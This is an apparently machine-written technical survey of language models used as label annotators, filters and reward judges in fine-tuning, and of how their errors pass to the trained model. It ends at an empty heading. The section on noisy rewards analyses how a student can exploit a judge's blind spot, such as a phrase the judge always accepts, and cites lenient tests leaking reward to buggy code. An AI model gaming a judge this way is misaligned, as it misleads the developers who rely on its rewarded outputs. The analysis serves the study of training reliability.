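# Language models as annotators and judges for fine-tuning on noisy data, and how their errors pass to the trained model

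## Noisy labels and the roles a language model can play in training

A language model first learns general patterns of language from a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a fairly small set of examples for a particular task. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with a label, such as a film review with "positive" or a forum post with its topic. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives the label in the data a higher probability, whether or not that label is right. The person or program that assigns a label is an annotator, and a label that may differ from the true one is a noisy label.

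Developers now often use another language model to deal with noisy labels. It may look for suspect labels, replace them, or score the answers of the model in training. The model whose output steers the training is the guide, and the model being trained is the student. The student may average out the guide's random mistakes over many examples, but it may learn mistakes that follow a pattern.

### Where wrong labels come from

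Careful expert labelling is slow and expensive, so developers turn to cheaper sources. In crowd work, developers pay many people small sums to label items online, and the quality varies widely. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which 4,048 crowd workers had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks; individual workers agreed with the reference label on between 9% and 100% of items. Web scraping takes a label from the text around an item on its page. Automatic rules assign labels by keyword or database lookup. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong.

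*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared several sources of labels for the names of people, organisations, places and other entities in the same 5,885 news sentences. It scored each set of labels against a carefully corrected version using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked names that are right) and recall (the share of true names that the annotator marked). The noise share is 100 minus the F1 score.

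| Source of the labels | Noise share (%) | Most frequent error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5 | wrong type of name |
| Matching against knowledge bases | 31.3 | missed name |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6 | missed name |
| Rules and similar weak sources, majority vote | 40.4 | wrong type of name |
| GPT-3.5, with one worked example | 45.6 | ordinary word marked as a name |

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its score doesn't indicate how well current models perform. The last column matters more because each source makes its own kind of mistake. The language model marked too much.

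### Three kinds of label noise

Researchers who test remedies for noisy labels usually corrupt the labels in a clean dataset, so that they know exactly which ones are wrong. They use three methods, which Song and colleagues define by the probability that an item of true class *i* ends up with label *j*. A common test task, sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics, can illustrate all three.

Symmetric noise spreads label errors evenly across the wrong classes. With a noise rate τ and *c* classes, a label stays correct with probability 1 − τ and changes to each other class with probability τ/(*c* − 1). With 20 topics and τ = 0.2, a post about cars has an 80% chance of keeping its label "autos" and about a 1% chance of getting each of the 19 wrong labels.

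With asymmetric noise, some wrong labels are more likely than others. A post about cars is much more likely to be mislabelled "motorcycles" than "medicine", but these probabilities are the same for every post about cars, whatever it contains.

Under instance-dependent noise, the probability of a label also depends on the item's content and is written *p*(label = *j* | true class = *i*, text = *x*). Automatic rules produce noise of this kind. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) uses news texts in Hausa and Yorùbá labelled by such rules, one of which used a list of African countries and their capitals to find texts for the class "Africa". That rule would mislabel any football report that mentions Nairobi, and a student can learn the error because its cause is visible in the text.

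### Memorisation and the low-loss rule

The usual training loss for one item is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the label in the data. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.05 gives a loss of 3. Training reduces the loss, so a wrong label moves the parameters towards the wrong answer, and the effect is strongest when the model gives the right answer a high probability.

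Wrong labels can greatly reduce a fine-tuned model's accuracy. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Qwen2, a model with half a billion parameters, classified sentiment with 94.4% accuracy after training on clean reviews. Its accuracy fell to 90.7% with 20% of the labels flipped and to 57.7% with 40% flipped, when guessing gives about 50%. Typing errors in the reviews did almost no harm. The larger Llama-2 still reached 85.1% with 40% of the labels flipped.

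However, networks learn correct labels faster than wrong ones. Correct labels share a pattern, so thousands of them push the parameters in a common direction, while random errors push in scattered directions and largely cancel. To fit those errors, the network has to store them more or less one by one, which researchers call memorisation. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that an image classifier trained with 40% of its labels flipped at random fits the clean examples first and the false ones only later.

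Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, show the same thing especially clearly in small language models. They trained a model on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, with 5% of the answers replaced by wrong ones, and scored it on the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000 the model predicted the correct answer on nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although it had never received those answers in training. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers in the data, and by the end it had memorised nearly all of them. Even then, they could read the correct digit from a middle layer about half the time.

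In such cases, the network's memorisation does not carry over to new items. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured how much a small image network's predictions depended on the noisy labels beyond what the true class explains. This dependence grew on the training images as the network memorised their labels. It stayed near zero on held-out images with freshly drawn noisy labels, because such noise contains no rule that the network could apply to other images.

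An older practice, the low-loss rule, relies on the early gap between clean and noisy items. Practitioners train a model for a few passes over the data, compute each item's loss, and trust the items with low loss. *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces the idea to Arpit and colleagues (2017) and calls it a cornerstone of many later methods. In text classification, *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) reports that the losses form two clusters early in training, one for clean labels and one for noisy labels. Models do not always fit the clean labels first, however. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes arithmetic tasks on which models fitted the noisy labels first when each update used the whole training set.

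Studies of whether the rule works for pretrained models appear to conflict. In *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT, a widely used pretrained model, on two topic datasets with 20% wrong labels and found similar average confidence on clean and noisy items. They concluded that pretrained models memorise errors too early for their own confidence to be of much use, and that the signal should come from outside the model. But in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) permuted labels at random and found that BERT went through several epochs (passes over the data) without fitting the wrong labels at all. A simple clustering of the losses identified those labels with an F1 above 90%. The same network without pretraining showed no such period.

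The conflict may come partly from how confidence is measured. When Wang and colleagues sort doubtful items, they measure confidence as the model's highest class probability. If an item is mislabeled, the model can assign that probability to the true class and so be confident while having a high loss on the given label. If their comparison of averages used the same measure, it provides little evidence about the low-loss rule.

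The type of noise explains more about when pretrained models memorise wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues measured how often BERT's loss was higher for a randomly chosen wrong label than for a randomly chosen right one. With 70% symmetric noise, it was higher in more than 90% of comparisons. With labels made by rules, the loss separated wrong from right much less well, and BERT fitted both at similar rates. Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same difference over 100 epochs of training. A pretrained model fitted real annotation errors from the start but simulated errors only late, even when the simulation copied the real rates of confusion between classes. So the claim that pretrained models memorise wrong labels at once is too strong for random errors but about right for errors with a pattern, which are common in real datasets.

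The same study suggests how much a model could gain from better filtering. A model trained on the GPT-3.5 labels scored an F1 of 62.6 on clean test data. Stopping training at the ideal moment raised the score to only 63.6. Training only on the sentences whose labels were all correct raised it to 75.7, but this requires knowing which sentences those are.

### What a guide does

Researchers use a guide in the hope that it has not trained on the noisy labels and so does not repeat their errors. Suppose a post about cars is labelled "hardware". In filtering, the guide predicts a topic from the post alone. An agreement filter keeps the given label as clean if it matches the prediction and sets the item aside if it does not. If the guide makes the same mistake as the original annotator, the filter keeps the wrong label. In relabelling, the guide's prediction replaces the suspect label. The replacement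 can be a single topic or the guide's probabilities over all the topics, which can also show that "motorcycles" was a close alternative. Wang and colleagues combine filtering and relabelling in a method named LAFT.

Often the data starts with no labels, and a language model supplies all of them. The language model can also rate existing training examples for quality, so that developers keep only the highest-rated ones. Its preferences then affect which examples the trained model learns from, even though it doesn't change any answers.

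Open-ended tasks such as writing or advice may have no fixed set of labels. The guide then judges whole responses, either choosing the better of two or giving each a score. Two training methods account for much of the use of these judgments.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the student on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each marked with the judge's choice. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the student. If the judge chooses wrongly, training pushes the student towards the worse response.

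In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the student writes several responses to one prompt, and the judge's score for each response is its reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides by the standard deviation. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. The judge therefore does harm if it favours a particular kind of response, but not if it overscores every response by the same amount.

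### Measuring agreement, and two kinds of error

Accuracy, the share of items on which an annotator matches the reference, is misleading when one class is rare. If 50 of 1,000 comments are personal attacks, an annotator that never reports an attack is 95% accurate. A second annotator that catches 30 of the attacks and wrongly flags 20 harmless comments is 96% accurate, which is only slightly higher. F1 for the attack class shows the difference more clearly. The second annotator's precision and recall are both 0.6, so its F1 is 0.6, while the first annotator's F1 is 0 because it finds no attacks.

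Another approach is to correct the agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement two annotators would reach by chance if each kept its own label frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The second annotator has a *p*ₒ of 0.96 and a *p*ₑ of 0.905, so its kappa is 0.58, while the first annotator's is 0. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also handles several annotators, missing labels and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

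All of these measures count errors but do not show whether the errors are random or systematic. A random error does not depend on anything about the item other than its true answer. For example, a crowd worker might click the wrong button on one post in twenty, whatever the post contains. Symmetric and asymmetric noise are both random in this sense. A systematic error recurs on items with a particular feature, as in instance-dependent noise.

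*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) works through a case of systematic error. A language model scored how specific ten students' study goals were, on a scale from 0 to 2. It matched the experts on three goals and was exactly one point too high on the other seven. Accuracy would have been the same 30% if the seven errors had gone up and down at random. The average squared disagreement was 0.7, against 0.9 for scores paired at random, so alpha was 1 − 0.7/0.9, or 0.222. Fang and colleagues found the problem by reading the disagreements. The model's written reasons suggested that it was also giving credit to goals for being measurable and actionable, which the experts treated as separate qualities. After several rounds of revisions to the prompt, alpha rose to 0.894.

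## What theory predicts when the guide makes mistakes

Symmetric noise is the easiest kind for a student to overcome. With *c* classes and noise rate τ, the true label stays the most likely one as long as 1 − τ > τ/(*c* − 1), or τ < (*c* − 1)/*c*. For the 20 newsgroup topics, that limit is 95%. If 90% of the labels are wrong, a post about cars has a 10% chance of the label "autos" and only a 4.7% chance of each other label. A student that sees enough similar posts can still learn the right label, because it is the most common one among them.

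### Random errors and the choice of loss

When noise depends only on the true class, researchers describe it with a transition matrix *T*. The entry *T*ᵢⱼ is the probability that an item of class *i* gets label *j*, so the diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct label. The true class remains the most likely label if each diagonal entry is the largest in its row. Asymmetric noise breaks this condition at a lower error rate than symmetric noise. If every mislabeled car post is labeled "motorcycles" instead of "autos", the condition fails once 50% of car posts are mislabeled, however many other topics there are.

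The usual loss, −log *p*, trains the student to match the whole noisy row. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) explains that, with losses of this type and unlimited data, the best model reproduces the noisy distribution of labels rather than the clean one. With 20% symmetric noise, the student would give "autos" a probability of 0.8 on a post plainly about cars, so its top choice would be right but its confidence would be too low.

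Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for losses that have the same best model with and without noise. Their condition, which they call symmetry, is that the losses on all *c* possible labels add up to a constant *C* for any output of the model. Mean absolute error is symmetric because it is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the label, and the probabilities sum to 1, but the usual loss, cross-entropy, is not symmetric.

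The proof takes a few lines. Let *R* be a model's average loss on clean labels. Under symmetric noise the label is right with probability 1 − τ, and the losses on the wrong labels add up to *C* − *R* on average. The model's loss on noisy labels is therefore

(1 − τ)*R* + τ(*C* − *R*)/(*c* − 1) = constant + [1 − τ*c*/(*c* − 1)] *R*.

The factor in square brackets is positive exactly when τ < (*c* − 1)/*c*, the same limit as before. With 20 classes and 20% noise, the factor is 0.79. The noise shrinks the differences in loss between models but keeps their order, so the best model on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. For asymmetric noise, Ghosh and colleagues need stronger assumptions. Each diagonal entry of *T* must be the largest in its row, the loss must stay within a fixed range, and some model must reach zero loss on the clean data, which they admit is restrictive.

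*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for turning non-symmetric losses into symmetric ones. In *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a symmetric loss for guided fine-tuning, in which a language model replaces labels that look suspect and the students learn from the replacements.

The theorem probably does not cover this use. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, compared simulated symmetric noise with labels from Llama-3-70B on a dataset of semantic relations. About half the labels were wrong in both cases. The simulated errors were spread almost evenly, but the language model's accuracy varied widely between classes, and its mistakes depended on how the classes were related. Three language models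 confused the classes in similar ways.

### Why more data may not help

A transition matrix averages over all the items in a class, so it can hide a group of items that the guide consistently mislabels. Suppose a guide labels 80% of car posts "autos" and 20% "electronics". The diagonal entry is the largest in its row. But the 20% may be the posts about car stereos, all of which the guide labels "electronics". The noise rate on those posts is then 100%, which is above any of the limits.

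Ghosh and colleagues allow the noise rate to vary between items, but their theorem then requires that errors on each item spread evenly over the wrong classes, that the noise rate on every item stays below (*c* − 1)/*c*, and again that some model has zero clean loss. A language model usually breaks the limit on the noise rate. With a fixed prompt and no random sampling, it gives an item the same label every time, so the noise rate is 0% on the items it gets right and 100% on the rest. For this reason, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the standard noise models do not describe training on another model's labels.

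A fixed guide's errors can still behave like random ones if the student cannot distinguish the affected items from similar items that the guide labels correctly. For example, a two-class task might include a group of posts that the student cannot tell apart and that have the same true label. If 101 of these posts are drawn independently, the majority label is right about 98% of the time when the guide labels 60% of such posts correctly, and wrong about 98% of the time when it labels only 40% correctly. More data makes the student more confident in whichever label the guide gives most often, which for car stereos is "electronics".

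### What an agreement filter lets through

Suppose an agreement filter compares given labels of accuracy *a* with the choices of a guide of accuracy *g*. If their errors are independent, both are right on a share *ag* of the items. Both are wrong on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*), but the filter keeps such an item only if they choose the same wrong label. When the errors in the given labels are uniform, the chance of that is 1/(*c* − 1). The share of kept labels that are wrong is then

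*w*/(*ag* + *w*), where *w* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*)/(*c* − 1).

With 20 classes, 20% uniform noise and a guide that is 75% accurate, the guide and the given label are both right on 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of items, and they agree on a wrong label on 0.2 × 0.25/19 = 0.26%. A filter that keeps only the items where they agree therefore keeps about 60.3% of the data, and only 0.4% of what it keeps is wrong, even though the guide is less accurate than the labels it checks. The filter also throws away a quarter of the correct labels.

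This result holds even if the guide's errors are not uniform. If the given labels err evenly over the 19 wrong topics, independently of the guide, then the chance that two wrong labels match is 1/19, whichever wrong topics the guide tends to choose. The filter will therefore work very well on a clean dataset with added symmetric noise, even if the guide is strongly biased. Real annotators and guides, however, may both confuse "autos" with "motorcycles". If all their errors go to the same neighbouring topic, they agree on a wrong label for 5% of items instead of 0.26%, and 7.7% of the kept labels are wrong.

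If a developer uses the guide to relabel every item on which it disagrees with the existing label, the whole dataset ends up with the guide's labels. In the example, this would raise the error rate from 20% to 25%.

With two classes, two wrong labels always match, so the filter keeps every item that both the given label and the guide get wrong. Call the share of such items *s*, and suppose that the given labels and the guide are each wrong on 20% of items. Both are right on 0.6 + *s* of the items, so the filter keeps 0.6 + 2*s* of the data, and *s*/(0.6 + 2*s*) of the kept labels are wrong.

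| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Items kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same item | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Independent | 4% | 68% | 5.9% |
| Together on half of each one's errors | 10% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Always on the same items | 20% | 100% | 20% |

The guide's accuracy is 80% in every row, yet the filter does nothing in the last one, so a developer cannot predict how well the filter will work from accuracy alone. High agreement between the guide and the labels can be misleading, because at fixed accuracy the filter gets worse as agreement rises.

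The annotator and the guide can share errors without a common source, because some items are harder than others. Suppose both get the easy half of the items right, and on the other half each is wrong 40% of the time, independently. Each is then wrong on 20% of items overall, but both are wrong on 8%, and 10.5% of the kept labels are wrong, nearly twice the figure for full independence. Language models that judge one another may have much more in common than difficult items, and audits have measured how much their errors overlap.

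### Noisy rewards

A judge that marks responses right or wrong can make two kinds of error. Its false-positive rate (FP) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FN) is the share of right responses that it rejects. Suppose that these rates depend on nothing except whether the response is right. A right response then earns an average reward of 1 − FN and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

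*J* = 1 − FP − FN,

which statisticians call Youden's index. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write the expected reward as FP + *J* × *r*, where *r* is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO's subtraction of the group average removes the constant FP and leaves the true signal multiplied by *J*.

For example, a judge with FP = 0.3 and FN = 0.1 has *J* = 0.6. If half of a group's responses are right, the average reward is also 0.6. Right responses score 0.3 above that average, on average, and wrong ones 0.3 below it. With a perfect judge, both gaps would be 0.5. A judge that accepts everything or decides by coin toss has *J* = 0.

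Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole run of GRPO. Let *p* be the probability that the student gives a wrong response to a prompt, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In their model, *p* changes at a rate proportional to

−(*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)².

Everything in this expression except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction. When *J* is positive, wrong responses gradually disappear, and with unlimited training the student becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect judge. When *J* is zero, the rewards push the student in no particular direction. When *J* is negative, wrong responses gradually replace correct ones.

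The errors do affect the speed of training, and false negatives slow it particularly in the late stages. If the judge never rejects a right response, rewards vary less as wrong responses become rare. Dividing by the shrinking standard deviation then strengthens the remaining signal, and *p* falls in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is training time. Any constant rate of false rejections keeps the standard deviation from shrinking to zero, so *p* falls only as 1/*t*.

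The prediction of equal final accuracy depends on assumptions that real training often breaks. The model describes average behaviour over many small updates, and it assumes that the student sometimes produces a right response, because training cannot reinforce a response that never appears. It also leaves out the penalty that many developers add to keep the student close to its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, and without division by the standard deviation, the best policy multiplies the initial odds of a right response by *e*^(*J*/β). For even initial odds and β = 0.2, final accuracy is 99.3% with a perfect judge and 95.3% with *J* = 0.6. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lower final accuracy in runs with this penalty or a fixed training budget.

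The most important assumption is that the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of right responses and accepts 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but accepts every wrong response that begins with a certain phrase. If 1% of the student's wrong responses begin that way, FP is 10.9% and *J* is 0.79, which looks safe. But a wrong response with the phrase always receives a reward of 1, while a right response receives 0.9 on average, so training can make the phrase more common. If all the wrong responses come to use it, FP reaches 100% and *J* falls to −0.1, although the judge has not changed.

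So a developer cannot rely on a single measurement of *J* made before training. It describes the judge on the responses that the student gives at that moment, and an average over many prompts can hide those on which *J* is negative. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a milder version of this problem with program tests that were too lenient. Wrong programs did not become more common on average, but close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could predict. Other training runs have tested the predictions about *J* more directly, with mixed results.

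### How a student can beat its guide

So far the student has had only the guide's labels to learn from, but a pretrained student has already learned a good deal about the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (December 2023) tested how much this prior learning helps. They fine-tuned a small model (the guide) on true labels, used it to label new items, and fine-tuned a much larger model (the student) on those labels. They also trained the large model on true labels to find its ceiling. They then measured the share of the gap between guide and ceiling that the student recovered. If the guide scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

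Students beat their guides in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students recovered almost none of the gap when the guide was very small. Results were weakest for predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%. This task is the closest of the three to a judge's work, so the results are less encouraging for model-made rewards than for model-made labels.

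Burns and colleagues wrote that, with infinite data, a student that fits the guide's labels should imitate the guide perfectly and recover none of the gap. They saw signs of this even within one pass over the data. When the student was much larger than the guide, its true accuracy often rose and then fell as it began to fit the guide's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires true labels.

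An extra loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the guide, raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest guide and the largest student. A loss designed for noisy labels did no better than the usual one. This fits the theory, since the guide's errors were not the kind that such losses tolerate. In a simplified experiment, the researchers compared random errors with errors that the student could reproduce exactly from its own features. They concluded that students generalise better when the guide's errors are hard to imitate.

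Lang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Two texts are neighbours if, say, one is a paraphrase of the other, and the theorem assumes that the student gives neighbours the same label. If a mislabelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours, the student cannot copy the mistake without also getting those neighbours wrong. They measure this with an expansion factor *m*. Any large enough set that contains a share *u* of the correctly labelled items must have at least a share *mu* of the mislabelled items as neighbours. With *m* = 0.8, a student that is right on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews must also be right on at least 72% of the mislabelled ones.

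Their bound applies to each class separately. If the guide is wrong on a share *e* of the class, with *e* below one half, and the student fits the guide's labels fairly well and always treats neighbours alike, then

student's true error ≤ its disagreement with the guide + *e*(1 − 3*m*/2).

A perfect student disagrees with the guide on exactly a fraction *e* of the items. Therefore, *m* must be above 2/3 for the bound to guarantee that such a student beats its guide.

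They tested this on film reviews with a very crude guide, which labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. Among the negative reviews that the rule labelled, *m* was about 0.85. The rule was wrong on 11% of them, and the student was wrong on at most 4% over five runs. Among the positive reviews, *m* was about 0.50. The rule was wrong on 33%, and the worst of the five students was wrong on 35%. So the student corrected its guide on the negative reviews but could fail to do so on the positive ones. It also did much better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word, with worst-case errors of 16% and 29%, which matters to developers who train only on a guide's confident labels.

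What the student learns also depends on how the text is represented. In this experiment, the student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained model's representation of each review. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could fit the guide's labels perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and would then learn nothing else.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, approach the problem through geometry. They consider tasks with numerical answers and measure error by the average squared difference. The disagreement that remains between student and guide after training is the misfit. Their theorem is

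student's error ≤ guide's error − misfit.

The proof assumes that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it, and that the set contains the true function. The convexity condition holds when training adjusts only the last linear layer. Training picks the function in the set that is closest to the guide. Because the set is convex, the lines from this function to the guide and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version with extra error terms for limited data and a set that only comes close to containing the true function.

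The theorem also shows when the student gains nothing. Suppose a judge scores essays by their quality plus half a point for each standard deviation of extra length, and length is unrelated to quality. The judge's squared error is 0.25. A student whose last layer can use quality but not length cannot fit the length bonus, so its misfit is 0.25 and its error is zero. A student that can use both fits the judge exactly, so its misfit is zero and its error is 0.25, the same as the judge's. A more capable student may therefore copy a systematic error more closely, because it has the features needed to represent it. Burns and colleagues found the opposite trend in their experiments, where larger students copied fewer of the guide's mistakes, but they trained on limited data and expected future models to be better imitators.

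*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. It measures misfit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and depends on their order. The guarantee requires the student to minimise this divergence with the distributions in the opposite order from ordinary fine-tuning. The student must also be a blend of many output layers on a fixed representation, and the guarantee has an error term that shrinks as the number of output layers grows. Neither theorem covers ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network.

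### How many human labels a judge can save

A developer can use some human labels to correct for a judge's suspected systematic errors. To estimate a model's accuracy, the developer averages the judge's scores over a large set of responses, then adds the average of the human score minus the judge's score on a small set scored by both. If the human labels are right, the estimate is unbiased, however biased the judge is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied how much human labeling this method can save.

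A theorem limits how much a judge's scores can add to human labels when scores are right-or-wrong and items are chosen at random. No unbiased method that combines the two can estimate a model's accuracy more precisely than 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels would alone, where ρ is the correlation between the human and the judge's scores. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most two. A developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels therefore still needs at least 500, even with unlimited free judgments.

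The saving is often smaller. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of all the model's answers and wrongly accepts another 5%. The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time but misses half of the model's mistakes. Here ρ² is about 0.20, so the developer still needs about 800 of the 1,000 human labels. Dorner and colleagues show that without any human labels, even a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by up to 15 points, so it can reverse the order of two models that are almost 30 points apart.

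In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the best possible factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Using probabilities from the judge instead of yes-or-no answers helped somewhat. The same limit applies to crowd workers whose labels are no more accurate than the model under evaluation. The limit loosens when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could raise the factor to four.

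## Studies comparing language-model labels with human labels

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) is an early study comparing ChatGPT with crowd workers at labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles for relevance, stance, topic and framing. ChatGPT was given instructions but no examples, and was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of crowd work.

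ChatGPT's labels also matched across repeated runs more often than labels from different crowd workers or trained annotators matched each other. This is weak evidence of quality, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. Crowd workers are also a weak baseline, and later studies have often compared models with more careful annotators.

### Fourteen political science tasks

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared labels from 13 language models with their own. They used 14 yes-or-no questions, each from a different published political science study, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. For each question, the models and the three researchers each labelled the same 100 randomly drawn texts, using the same codebook (the written rules for assigning labels). The models ranged from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to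 GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The researchers didn't train together or discuss hard cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked.

The three human annotators agreed much more on some tasks than on others. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric. On the seven tasks where they agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the human average was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44. These models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and both kinds of agreement were lower on the second set of tasks.

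The models also had more trouble with the texts that people disagreed on. The researchers took two of the three people at a time, called a text clear if those two agreed and ambiguous if they did not, and compared each model with the third person. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the third person on 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones, where a coin toss would match 50%. On the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%. The published agreement rates imply that the third person matched the other two on roughly 92% of clear texts in the first group and 81% in the second, so the average model came close to a human coder on clear texts.

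Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three human annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between those annotators and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two older models with about seven billion parameters did worse under the longer instructions.

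They also recruited 165 crowd workers, who labelled 20 texts from each task. The crowd workers had more trouble with the ambiguous texts too, but overall they agreed with the three people clearly less than the models did. The ranking that Gilardi and colleagues found in 2023 therefore still holds when no human label is treated as the truth.

The evidence doesn't fully support Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that there is little empirical reason to prefer careful human coding on quality alone. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more than they did, which would have given the models a harder standard to match. Also, a text that divides both people and models may be ambiguous, or it may be hard, with one right answer that many annotators miss. The difference matters for training because either label may be defensible for an ambiguous text, but on a hard one the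 annotator and the guide may make the same mistake, which an agreement filter lets through.

### Which humans, and which labels

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) examines how well papers on natural language processing (NLP) describe their human annotators. Researchers read 41 papers and recorded up to 26 details about each of 72 annotation tasks, such as how many people took part and what they earned. At least two people labelled each paper independently, then agreed on a consensus. Six models also labelled the papers. The best, Gemini-3.1-Pro, matched the consensus on 79.9% of labels, while pairs of people matched each other on 79.2%.

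The model's narrow lead comes from comparing its agreement with consensus labels to people's agreement with each other. A consensus label is easier to match because it contains fewer errors than one person's label. If two people and a model are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent and rarely coincide, the model matches a perfect consensus on 90% of items, while the two people match each other on only about 81%. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' study, Gemini matched 74.8% of the individual labels that people gave before reaching consensus. Alpha was still slightly higher for the model, at 0.602 against 0.585, so the fairest reading is a tie.

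They then used Gemini to extract the same details from 1,603 papers. Authors mentioned annotator training for only 18.7% of the 2,667 annotation tasks and released their guidelines for about a third. A reader who learns that a model matches human annotators therefore often can't tell how well prepared those humans were.

In two smaller comparisons, the model did slightly better than people. In *Auto-Features* (2026), people and a model verified the links between car adverts and standard lists of car features. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a model's annotations of 25 records of AI agents doing research.

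| Task | Measure | Between humans | Model with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political texts, seven tasks with higher human agreement | alpha | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64, without Mistral 7B |
| Political texts, seven tasks with lower human agreement | alpha | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44, without Mistral 7B |
| Details of annotation in NLP papers | exact match | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Features in car adverts | kappa | 0.641 | 0.682 |
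| Records of AI agents' research | raw agreement | 92.6% | 95.7% |

The figures for car adverts come from different sets of items, because two people labelled the same task in only 108 cases, while the model relabelled all 1,301. *Auto-Features* therefore claims only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator, and the rest of the table supports about the same claim.

### Tasks where models or people do poorly

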